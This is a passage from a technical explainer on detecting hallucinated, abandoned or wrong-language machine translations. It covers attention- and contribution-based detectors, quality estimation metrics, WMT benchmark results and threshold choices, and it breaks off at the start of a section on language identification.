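πⱼ = (1/m) × Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The result, π, is a distribution over the n source tokens that sums to 1.

An older rule used much the same information. It calculated the share of source tokens whose attention, summed over all output tokens, was below 0.2. This share depends heavily on the length of the output. If the average attention distribution over five source tokens is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.90), a six-token output gives totals of 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.24 and 5.40, so 60% of the source tokens count as ignored. A 12-token output with the same distribution doubles every total, and the share drops to zero.

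Guerreiro and colleagues instead measured how far the distribution is from a normal one. They used optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. The cost of turning distribution p into distribution q is

W(p, q) = min over γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ × c(i, j)

where γᵢⱼ is the amount moved from position i to position j, and c(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit that far. The minimum is over every set of moves that turns p into q.

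Their first version, Wass-to-Unif, compares π with a uniform distribution, in which each source token has a share of 1/n. Every move costs 1, whatever the distance, and leaving attention where it is costs nothing. The cheapest plan leaves as much as possible in place, so the cost is simply the amount that has to move. This equals half the sum of the differences:

Wass-to-Unif = ½ × Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

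With five source tokens, the uniform share is 0.20.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated attention | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Spread attention | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the first row, 0.70 of the attention has to move away from the fifth token. The differences are 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.70, which add up to 1.40, and half of that is 0.70. In the second row, only 0.05 has to move, from the first token to the last. The largest possible distance is 1 − 1/n, or 0.80 for five tokens and 0.95 for 20, so a single threshold isn't equally strict for short and long sources.

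A uniform distribution is an arbitrary standard, since a good translation doesn't have to use every source token equally. Wass-to-Data replaces it with attention distributions from the same model's good translations. Guerreiro and colleagues stored the distributions for the 250,000 translations in a held-out collection that scored highest on COMET, a learned quality metric. For each new translation, they selected up to 1,000 stored distributions from outputs within 10% of its length. They calculated the distance to each and averaged the four smallest, so a normal translation needs to resemble only a few of the stored examples. They advise against using only the nearest one because the result can be unstable.

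For this comparison, the cost of a move is the number of positions it covers. The distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two running totals. In the table's first row, the running totals are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.10 and 1.00. If the second row is the stored example, its running totals are 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.00, and the distance is 0.23 + 0.41 + 0.59 + 0.75 = 1.98. If the first row is reversed, so that the first token gets 0.90, the distance is 1.58. Wass-to-Unif is 0.70 for both orders, so only Wass-to-Data depends on which tokens receive the attention.

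The restriction on length helps catch repetitive output. A model stuck in a loop produces a translation far too long for its source. The detector then compares the model's attention over that short source with its attention for other long translations, most of which had longer sources, and the mismatch raises the score.

Wass-to-Unif is better at finding fully detached hallucinations, while Wass-to-Data is better at finding the other kinds. If the Wass-to-Unif score is higher than 99.9% of the scores for good translations, Wass-Combo uses that score, rescaled to match Wass-to-Data. Otherwise, it uses the Wass-to-Data score. Both measures are quick to compute. On a machine without a graphics processor, Wass-to-Unif took less than half a second for all 3,415 translations in the labelled dataset, and Wass-to-Data took a little over four minutes, or about 0.07 seconds each.

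Wass-Combo cannot detect a model that copies the source word for word, because each output token draws on the matching source token and the attention looks normal. This matters for language models because some, such as Llama 2 in the tests described earlier, repeat a question instead of translating it. A simple comparison of the two texts can detect exact copies. A model that answers the question may be harder to detect, because a good answer also depends on the source.

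### Does attention show what influenced the output?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) is the best-known objection to reading attention weights. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither held consistently. In one example, a model rated a film review as negative while attending strongly to the word "waste". They constructed another set of weights that favoured words such as "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

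Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, an older design, on classification and question answering, so their results don't carry over directly to translation. A detector can also use attention as long as hallucinations come with unusual attention patterns, even if those patterns don't explain the model's output. But if the pattern is just a symptom, a different kind of failure may not produce it.

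Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined the question in a German–English NMT model. They found that output words often attended to the final full stop or the marker for the end of the sentence, which contain little information about the source. The explanation lies in what attention does with its weights. An attention head produces

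z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector, which holds the information that source token j supplies. For the end marker, this vector was close to zero. Suppose the end marker has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, while a content word has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1. The marker adds a vector of length 0.009 and the content word one of length 0.1, which is 11 times as long.

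When the model attends to the end marker, it therefore takes little from the source at that step. This is often appropriate. After "ladies and", for example, the model can predict "gentlemen" from the output so far, with little need for the German text. The token used for this purpose can vary even between copies of a model. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the same model from five random starting points, one of the five used the final punctuation mark instead of the end marker. A rule that flags heavy attention to one particular token would therefore be fragile.

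*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. This corrects for tokens that receive high attention weights but contribute almost nothing. However, the measure covers only one attention block, and a translation depends on many layers.

### Tracing contributions through the whole model

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extends ALTI, a method for encoders, to encoder-decoder models. The extended method, ALTI+, follows the influence of each token through all the layers. It estimates how much the source and the output prefix, the text the model has already written, each contribute to a prediction.

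Within an attention block, the new vector for a token is a sum of transformed vectors, one from each token it draws on, plus a constant term. ALTI+ treats a part as important if it is close to the whole:

dᵢⱼ = ‖x̃ᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖x̃ᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

Here x̃ᵢ is the new vector, Tᵢ(xⱼ) is the part that comes from token j, and the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. Suppose the new vector is (4, 2), with (3, 1) coming from one token and (1, 1) from another. The new vector's size is 6, and its distances from the two parts are 2 and 4. Subtracting these from the size gives 4 and 2, so the contributions are 67% and 33%.

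ALTI+ also accounts for the residual connection, which carries a token's existing vector past the attention block and adds it to the block's output. In cross-attention, this connection carries information from the output prefix. Raw cross-attention weights always sum to 1 over the source, even when the block adds almost nothing to the existing vector. ALTI+ divides the total between the source and the residual, so the source's share can be small.

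To combine the layers, ALTI+ adds up every route by which information from the source can reach the prediction:

Rˡ = PˡRˡ⁻¹ + Sˡ

Sˡ is the source's direct contribution at decoder layer l, after accounting for mixing in the encoder. Pˡ is the contribution from the decoder's own vectors, which already hold source information from earlier layers. Rˡ is the running total of the source's contribution, and at the first layer it equals Sˡ. Suppose, as a simplification, that the source directly contributes 0.3 at every layer and position, and the decoder's own vectors contribute the other 0.7. The total is 0.3 after one layer, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51 after two, and 0.88 after six. With a direct contribution of 0.1, the total after six layers is 0.47. Averaging the totals over the output tokens gives one score for the translation, and a low score suggests that the model may have ignored the source.

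Ferrando and colleagues checked the cross-attention contributions against word matches that people had marked in 508 German–English sentence pairs. The contributions had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw attention weights. The researchers then provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the output prefix, and the source's contribution fell sharply.

The source's normal contribution also varies by language. In a multilingual model, it was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. A threshold set on French could therefore raise many false alarms on Zulu, although the model may also be more likely to hallucinate in Zulu. ALTI+ also can't show why the model chose one word over another, because it traces influence on the decoder's last vector but leaves out the final step that turns this vector into probabilities.

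### Concentrated and static contributions

Xu and colleagues used a different way to measure contributions, called layerwise relevance propagation (LRP). Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had adapted it to the transformer. LRP starts with the score of the predicted token and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. In the version that both groups used, only inputs that push the result upwards receive a share. If a unit with a relevance of 1 has inputs of 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Nothing is lost on the way, so the shares at output step t always add up:

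Rₜ(source) + Rₜ(output prefix) = 1

Voita and colleagues found that the source's share normally falls as a translation gets longer, and drops sharply at the end marker. When they started the model's output with the beginning of an unrelated sentence, even just one token, the source's share fell much further. They took this as a sign that hallucinating models rely too little on the source and too much on their own output.

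Xu and colleagues tested that idea on hallucinations that a model had written itself. They introduced misspellings, capital letters or an extra first word into English sentences and kept 2,200 cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one. The source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. The earlier experiments, including the one with ALTI+, had disturbed the output prefix, which may itself have caused the drop they found. The source's total share is therefore a less reliable sign of hallucination than those experiments suggested.

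The distribution of the source's share was more informative. Xu and colleagues scaled the contributions so that the average source token has a value of 1:

R̄(xᵢ) = (1/T) × Σₜ n × Rₜ(xᵢ) / Rₜ(source)

T is the number of output tokens. The researchers then counted the share of source tokens above a threshold. In the earlier concentrated example, the scaled values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 4.5. With a threshold of 0.5, only one of the five tokens is above it. In the spread example, all five are. Hallucinations depended on fewer source tokens, and especially on those at the start of the source.

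Hallucinations were also static, meaning that the model kept drawing on the same source tokens as it wrote. To measure this, Xu and colleagues divided the output into groups of k tokens and averaged the source contributions within each group. They then calculated the cosine between neighbouring groups:

sₖ = average of cos(R̄_g, R̄_g₊₁) over all neighbouring groups

R̄_g is the average contribution vector for group g. The score is 1 if the pattern never changes and 0 if neighbouring groups draw on entirely different tokens. Trying several group sizes helps detect repetition, because a three-token loop can vary from one token to the next even though every group of three looks the same.

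The next table shows how far hallucinations differ from normal translations of the same sentences, in standard deviations. If hallucinations are concentrated and static, the first two rows should be negative and the last two positive.

| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Other hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens above the threshold, from attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Share of source tokens above the threshold, from LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
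| Staticity, from attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |
| Staticity, from LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |

Raw attention and LRP agree on repetitive output, which is easier to notice. On more fluent hallucinations, raw attention gives results in the wrong direction on both measures. This strongly supports measuring contributions, because both methods were applied to the same translations from the same model.

Raw attention may still show the static pattern in some settings. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) repeated the optimal-transport analysis at each decoder layer and at each output step. Cross-attention in hallucinated translations was more concentrated, moved less from step to step and differed less between layers. The paper describes a decoder whose attention stays on a few irrelevant source positions from the first step.

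Xu and colleagues built their detector from these patterns, using a neural network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the scaled contributions of the first and last few source tokens, and staticity scores for several group sizes. They trained it on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations caused by altering the source, and tested it on unaltered text. Removing the staticity scores reduced its performance the most.

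LRP takes a lot of computation, so they cut sources to 40 tokens and traced influence back through only the ten most recent output tokens. The detector can also miss hallucinations that result from a lack of knowledge. In one case, the model badly mistranslated a long passage of a German customs rule, probably because the passage contained rare words, but the contributions showed no sign of a breakdown.

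### Models without cross-attention

Seq-Logprob needs only token probabilities, so an operator can also calculate it for a decoder-only model. Detectors that use attention or contributions are harder to transfer because researchers built them for encoder-decoder models, which keep the source apart from the output. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference. Cross-attention divides a total weight of 1 among the source tokens alone, whereas a decoder-only model divides it among the whole sequence, so the source shares that weight with any instruction or worked example in the prompt and with everything the model has written.

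Fu and colleagues call the result attention degeneration. If attention is spread evenly over a source of N tokens and an output of i tokens, each source token's weight is 1/(N + i), compared with 1/N in cross-attention. With 20 source tokens and 60 output tokens, the source as a whole receives 25% of the attention instead of 100%. Real attention isn't spread evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but it implies that a fixed threshold for attention to the source would tend to flag long translations even when they are good.

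One substitute for cross-attention is to cut the source's part out of the larger attention table and rescale each output token's row so that it sums to 1. Suppose an output token's attention weights are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 on a three-token source and 0.90 on everything else. Rescaling changes the source weights to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The optimal-transport calculations would then work as before. But rescaling hides that the source received only 10% of the attention, so a detector should probably keep that total as a separate measure.

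The cut-out table can still be misleading. Information from the source may reach the output indirectly, through later prompt tokens that have already incorporated it. Some tokens, often the first in the sequence, also receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such tokens are useful for detecting hallucinations mainly when their value vectors are also large, so the attention weight alone is not enough, as in NMT models. Another option is to train a classifier to learn which attention patterns matter, as *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) does for models that transcribe or translate speech.

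Contribution methods can trace the indirect routes by which input tokens affect the output. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI to Llama-2 and to Tower, a version of Llama-2 with further training for translation. They added up the contributions from each part of the prompt and averaged them over the output tokens. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first worked example in its prompt, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. Low source contribution was a good sign of hallucination in Tower, but not in Llama-2. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of this kind.

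A low source share is harder to interpret in a language model because other parts of the prompt can legitimately influence the translation. The order of the prompt also affects the shares. In the models without special training on translations, the first worked example contributed more than any other in over 95% of cases. Comparing each part's share with its usual share under the same prompt, in the manner of Wass-to-Data, would probably be safer than using one fixed threshold. The method also requires so much computation that Zaranis and colleagues limited their tests to models with seven billion parameters and had to leave out examples with long prompts.

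A low contribution from the instruction can't by itself show that a model has abandoned its task, because a low contribution is normal. When Zaranis and colleagues added an instruction to translate at the start of the prompt, it contributed far less than the examples or the source. The source's contribution may not help either if the model answers a question in the source instead of translating it, since the answer about Paris depends on the words "capital" and "France". The pattern of contributions across the source tokens might still differ from that of a translation, but Zaranis and colleagues did not test outputs of this kind.

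## How do quality estimation models score a translation without a reference?

Quality estimation (QE) uses a separate model to predict how a person would rate a translation, given only the source and the output. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't need a reference translation, which live traffic rarely has. It also suits operators who can't measure attention or contributions.

QE models learn from translations that people have rated, so the rating method determines what a score means. Researchers use three main methods.

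| Method | What the annotator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Gives the whole translation one number | 0 to 100, higher is better |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | Marks each error, with its type and severity | A total penalty, usually 1 per minor error and 5 per major error |
| Error span annotation (ESA) | Marks errors and their severity, then gives an overall number | 0 to 100, higher is better |

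### Predicting a human rating

CometKiwi, one of the best reference-free metrics of 2022, is still a standard baseline. It belongs to the COMET family of learned metrics and starts from InfoXLM, an encoder that its developers had already trained on text in many languages. The source and the output enter the encoder together as one sequence. Self-attention therefore runs across both texts, and the vector for an output word can include information about the source word it translates. A small network called a regression head then turns the encoder's vectors into a single number:

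ŷ = head(encoder(output, source))

During training, the developers adjust the encoder and the head to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted rating ŷ and the human rating y:

Loss = (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

If people rated a translation at 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the sum and a prediction of 0.4 adds 0.25. The ratings are direct assessments, mostly from the WMT contests. The WMT ratings date from 2017 to 2019 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*), so CometKiwi learned from the output of systems that are now very old. Its scores run from about 0 to 1 but aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a translation has an 80% chance of being correct.

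MetricX-25, from Google, applies the same idea to a much larger model. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, took Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and converted it from a decoder into an encoder. MetricX-25 averages the encoder's token vectors and passes the result to a regression head. Some of its training examples include a reference and some don't, so it can score a translation either way. The reference made little difference in tests. For English–German, MetricX-25 ordered 55.5% of translation pairs as human raters did with a reference and 54.8% without one. For English–Spanish, it did slightly better without one.

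Two features of MetricX-25 are relevant to abandonment. Unlike CometKiwi's, its input includes the names of the source and target languages. Juraska and colleagues also added a small number of artificial failures to the training data, including translations with missing or extra content and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. They gave many of these a penalty of 25, the worst score on the scale. Training data made up only of rated real translations would seldom include such cases.

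### Lists of errors

An operator can't tell what went wrong from a single score. Error-span models also mark the faulty parts of the output. One of them, xCOMET, is an encoder that scores the whole translation and labels its tokens by error severity. GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, instead writes a list of errors, each with the faulty text, a severity and a category. If the faulty text is a comma or a short word, its location can be ambiguous, and 21% of the error spans in one English–German dataset occurred more than once in the text. GemSpanEval therefore adds neighbouring words until the quoted passage is unique.

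A general language model can do the same job from a prompt. GEMBA-MQM, a widely used LLM judge, prompts the model with MQM-style instructions and a few worked examples. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) presents TransRubric, which has a judge list each problem by type and severity and then give a score from 0 to 100. The judge also receives the translator's instruction, and failure to follow it is one of the problem types. Most of the other methods assume that the task was simply to translate.

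The usual way to turn an error list into a score is to add up the MQM penalties. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If a judge marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as minor, the penalty is 5 + 5 + 1 = 11.

This sum can be badly misleading when a model abandons the task. If the model answers a question instead of translating it, a judge might mark the whole answer as one major error, for a penalty of 5. The answer would then score better than the attempt to translate the Italian sentence. The "Non-translation" label that Freitag and colleagues added to MQM, with its penalty of 25, prevents this only if the judge's instructions include it and the judge applies it.

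Error lists also vary a great deal between judges and between people. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations, then measured how well other annotators and automatic judges found the same errors. The automatic judges included GEMBA-MQM, run with GPT-5.4, and their own system, ORBIT-MC, in which three language models list errors and another model merges the lists.

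| Annotator | Recall, all errors | Precision, all errors | Recall, serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 46.8% | 44.3% | 65.3% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 24.6% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| ORBIT-MC | 60.3% | 45.8% | 82.0% |

ORBIT-MC found more of the errors that linguists had marked than another linguist did, at about a twentieth of the cost. The choice of prompt explains part of the gap between judges. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, changing only the prompt raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 27.0 to 39.3. Adding poorly annotated worked examples to the best prompt made it worse.

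A judge can also score a translation without listing its errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) compared several kinds of prompt and chose one that asks GPT-5.4 for only a score, without reasons. They wanted low cost as well as accuracy, and a score alone takes far fewer output tokens than a list of errors.

### Comparing sentence embeddings

A simpler alternative is the cosine similarity that Dale and colleagues used, which compares LaBSE's embedding of the source, s, with its embedding of the output, t:

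cos(s, t) = (s · t) / (‖s‖ × ‖t‖)

The two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

LaBSE learned, without human ratings, to match each sentence with its translation among the translations of many other sentences. This is close to detecting detached output, because the wrong choices are real sentences about something else. CometKiwi learned mostly to tell better translation attempts from worse ones. LaBSE's training may help explain why it did so much better than Seq-Logprob in the test by Dale and colleagues, even though it was never meant to measure quality.

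This method can miss some errors. LaBSE encodes each text separately as a single vector, and a wrong number or name may barely change that vector. It also places sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language, so a faithful translation into the wrong language scores well, and an exact copy of the source has a cosine of 1, the highest possible. The score is harder to predict when the output answers a question instead of translating it. "The capital of France is Paris" shares most of its content with the question it answers, so its cosine is probably much higher than that of an unrelated sentence.

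BLASER-QE, which Meta released in 2023, adds human ratings to this approach. It uses a different encoder, SONAR, and replaces the cosine with a small trained network:

score = network(s, t, s ⊙ t, |s − t|)

Here s ⊙ t multiplies the two vectors position by position, and |s − t| is their absolute difference at each position. The network learned to predict human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Cosine similarity applies the same fixed rule to every position, whereas BLASER-QE can learn to give some differences more weight than others. It still can't use any detail that is missing from both embeddings.

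### Agreement with human ratings

WMT runs a yearly comparison of metrics and QE systems against human ratings. It measures agreement at two levels. At the system level, a metric should identify which of two translation systems is better. The official measure is soft pairwise accuracy (SPA):

SPA = average of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|) over all pairs of systems

Each p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. If the p-value is 0.02 for the human ratings and 0.05 for the metric's scores, the pair contributes 0.97. If the metric's scores instead strongly favor the other system, with a p-value of 0.98, the pair contributes 0.04. An uninformative metric gets about 0.5.

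Segment-level evaluation measures how closely a metric agrees with human raters about individual translations. In 2025, the measure was the share of pairs of translations of the same source text that the metric ranked the same way as the human raters, including ties. In 2026, it was Pairwise Difference Pearson, a correlation between the differences in the metric's scores and the differences in the human scores.

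The next table shows some of the 2026 results, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces from the official findings for eight translation directions.

| Evaluator, 2026 | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
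| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest average of the official entries. CometKiwi22 scored far lower, and was also behind chrF, which only counts the character sequences that an output shares with the reference. The Tencent team later ran TransRubric on the same data with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge and got 0.832, so asking for a detailed list of errors hardly improved on the plain judge. Large proprietary models may not be necessary either. The official findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

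The picture in 2025 was quite different.

| Evaluator, 2025 | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| Output-only metric | No | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| CometKiwi22 | No | 0.484 | 0.526 |

Language models were already the best at ranking systems, but they did poorly on individual translations, where measuring simple overlap with a reference worked better than almost every other method. Lavie and colleagues were surprised and could not fully explain this, but they point to deliberately difficult source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages. The segment-level figures for the two years can't be compared directly. The references also changed, as the organisers of WMT26 (2026) planned to make them by correcting machine output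 or by generating and selecting them automatically, instead of having people translate from scratch. Still, the ranking of evaluators changed so much on 2026's own measure that the newer judges have very likely improved at scoring single translations, which is what a monitor has to do.

The output-only metric in the 2025 table is one of two deliberately limited "sentinels" that the organisers included as a check. It scores the output without the source, so its score can reflect only whether the output looks like a good translator's work. It did better than CometKiwi22 at both levels. This is worrying for abandonment detection because a metric that doesn't use the source can agree with human ratings about as well as a real QE model, yet give a high score to a fluent answer to the source question.

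### Why agreement says little about abandonment

The WMT comparisons contain mostly genuine attempts at translation. In Wu and colleagues' study of 16 million translations, confirmed failures of all kinds made up about one output in 3,000. At that rate, roughly one pair of outputs in 1,500 would contain a failure. A metric could get every such pair wrong and lose less than 0.07 percentage points of pairwise accuracy, which is too little to notice in a ranking.

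*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that learned metrics train on limited data, usually valid translations, and can behave oddly on anything else. A regression head returns a score even for inputs unlike its training data, and nothing in training determines what the score for those inputs should be.

Tests designed to break the metrics support this concern. Lavie and colleagues list "fluent but semantically irrelevant content" among the weaknesses that such tests exposed in 2025. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) scored the output of unfinished Japanese–Chinese NMT models, the worst of which wrote repetitive nonsense. The metrics CometKiwi22, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had trouble ranking the worst models, and UvA-MT rated the nonsense about as highly as the best WMT submissions. Much like Seq-Logprob, UvA-MT uses the average likelihood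 of the output's tokens, which it gets from a calibrated Gemma 3 model. It may share Seq-Logprob's weakness, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Scores also depend on the language pair, for reasons unrelated to the translation being scored. In the WMT ratings up to 2023, the average human score ranged from 0.51 for German–Czech to 0.91 for Hindi–Bengali, partly because some years and languages had better systems. To test whether COMET learns such differences, Zouhar and colleagues retrained it without the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings. Its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. When they removed the highest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, the average for English–Chinese fell from 0.770 to 0.751. *XQ-MEval* (2026) finds a similar bias across nine metrics using artificial translations of controlled quality, and proposes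 rescaling the scores for each language. A single threshold for all languages would be stricter for some than for others.

### Tests on empty, unrelated and wrong-language output

Zouhar and colleagues also tested COMET metrics on output that no reader would accept. They replaced one commercial system's WMT23 translations with empty lines, good human-written sentences from a different test set, or those same sentences with their words scrambled. The table shows CometKiwi22's average scores.

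| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.800 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.787 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| Unrelated, scrambled | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.307 | 0.385 |
| Empty | 0.315 | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.467 |

On average, CometKiwi22 separates real translations from unrelated sentences by a wide margin. But its score for an empty translation depends on the source, even though an empty translation is equally useless for every source. With a threshold of 0.5, the average empty translation from German would pass. In 8 of 550 German–English cases, the empty translation scored higher than the real one. Across all eight directions tested, this happened in about 0.2% of cases, and in some of those the real translation may have been very bad.

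The unrelated sentences are also an easy test because they came from other documents. An answer to the source text, a refusal that quotes it or a comment on it usually shares some of its words and subject. Such outputs probably score somewhere between the unrelated sentences and the real translations, but the test can't show where.

For wrong-language output, the researchers used COMET-22, which uses a reference translation. They replaced translations in the intended language with the same system's translations of the same English sentences into other languages.

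| Requested language | Correct output | Wrong-language output | Unrelated sentence, right language | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | Ukrainian 0.797, Chinese 0.536 | 0.463 | 0.316 |
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | Russian 0.807, Chinese 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.329 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | Russian 0.655, Ukrainian 0.644 | 0.435 | 0.391 |

A Russian text scored only 0.025 below the correct Ukrainian one, even though the metric had a Ukrainian reference. The researchers left CometKiwi22 out of this test because its input doesn't indicate which language the user asked for. They recommend running language identification separately and setting the score to zero when the output is empty or in the wrong language.

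Knowles and colleagues have since run similar tests on newer metrics, for Japanese–Chinese. They used 40 items, from single punctuation marks to whole passages, and tested each one first as a source with an empty output, then as an output with an empty source, which is an extreme form of overgeneration. The judge mr7.2.1, which prompts Gemma 3, gave its lowest score to all 40 outputs that had no source. It also gave most of the empty outputs very low scores, but rated a few in the top half of its range when the missing text was a whole passage. MetricX-25 scored empty outputs around the middle of its range, even though its training data included artificial examples of missing content. Polycand-2, a COMET metric that also receives two other systems' translations for comparison, scored some of the passages that had no source near the middle of its range for real translations.

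For each of the 18 passages in the language test, the metrics scored a version entirely in English, which was the wrong language, and a version that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi22 scored the English version higher in 17 cases and MetricX-25 did so in 16, while mr7.2.1 always scored the mixed version higher. How a mixed text should score is debatable, but a user who asked for Chinese would be unlikely to prefer a text with none. The result for MetricX-25 suggests that naming the target language in the input doesn't ensure that a metric uses it. Juraska and colleagues added the language names mainly to help the model recognise when untranslated text was appropriate.

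These samples are small, and they don't include Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol or the other judges that did best in 2026. A capable language model could presumably recognise an empty or English output if prompted to check for it, but a fixed rule needs less compute and is more reliable. The Tencent team's benchmark uses such a rule, scoring every empty translation as zero. Refusals and added comments are harder to catch by rule. The WMT26 programme lists a challenge set by Vasileva on refusals, overgeneration and hallucination in translation systems, so researchers are starting to collect the examples needed to test QE models on these failures.

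### From a score to a decision

Operators need a decision about each output, and WMT26 (2026) introduced a task that requires one. A system must label each translation as error-free or not, without a reference, so that good translations can go out without human review. A translation counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 out of 100 and the annotators marked no errors in it. Failing to follow any extra instructions that came with the source also counts as an error.

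One class may be much larger than the other, so the organisers use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of plain accuracy:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "error-free" and "contains errors" labels, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones, in the same order. Suppose 300 of 1,000 translations are error-free, and a system labels 250 as error-free, 200 of them correctly. Then TP is 200, FP is 50, FN is 100 and TN is 650, which gives an MCC of 0.63. A system that labels every translation "contains errors" would be right 70% of the time, but its MCC is zero by convention.

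A good system for this task would keep abandoned outputs from going out unchecked, because they should never receive the error-free label. But the "contains errors" class also includes every translation with a clumsy phrase or a wrong comma, and MCC penalizes a system as much for missing a comma error as for missing a refusal. An operator who wants an alarm for abandonment needs a threshold near the bottom of the scale, where these systems have been tested least.

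Garland and Berger show two systems with similar ROC curves that behave quite differently once someone has to choose a threshold. This happens because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one system gives every good translation 90 and every bad one 30, while another gives them 90 and 88. Both have a perfect AUC, but the second works only with a threshold between 88 and 90. Garland and Berger couldn't be sure that a threshold set on 2025 data would suit the new ratings, so they preferred prompts whose MCC stayed high over a broad range of thresholds, even if its peak was slightly lower.

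Scores can also change when the translations stay the same. Zouhar and colleagues found that an outdated version of the COMET software gave one set of English–German translations an average score of 0.796, while the current version gave 0.837. Running the metric at 8-bit precision to save time raised its average score for Chinese–English from 0.799 to 0.872 and reduced its agreement with human ratings. LLM judges also vary between runs. When the Tencent team scored 651 translations ten times each with TransRubric, the standard deviation for a single translation averaged 3.3 points out of 100, so an output close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

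## How do language detectors catch output in the wrong language?

Learned metrics can miss output in the wrong language, so operators need a separate check for it. A language identifier can do this using only the output and the name of the requested language, and it is fast enough to run on every response.

### Why multilingual systems drift off target

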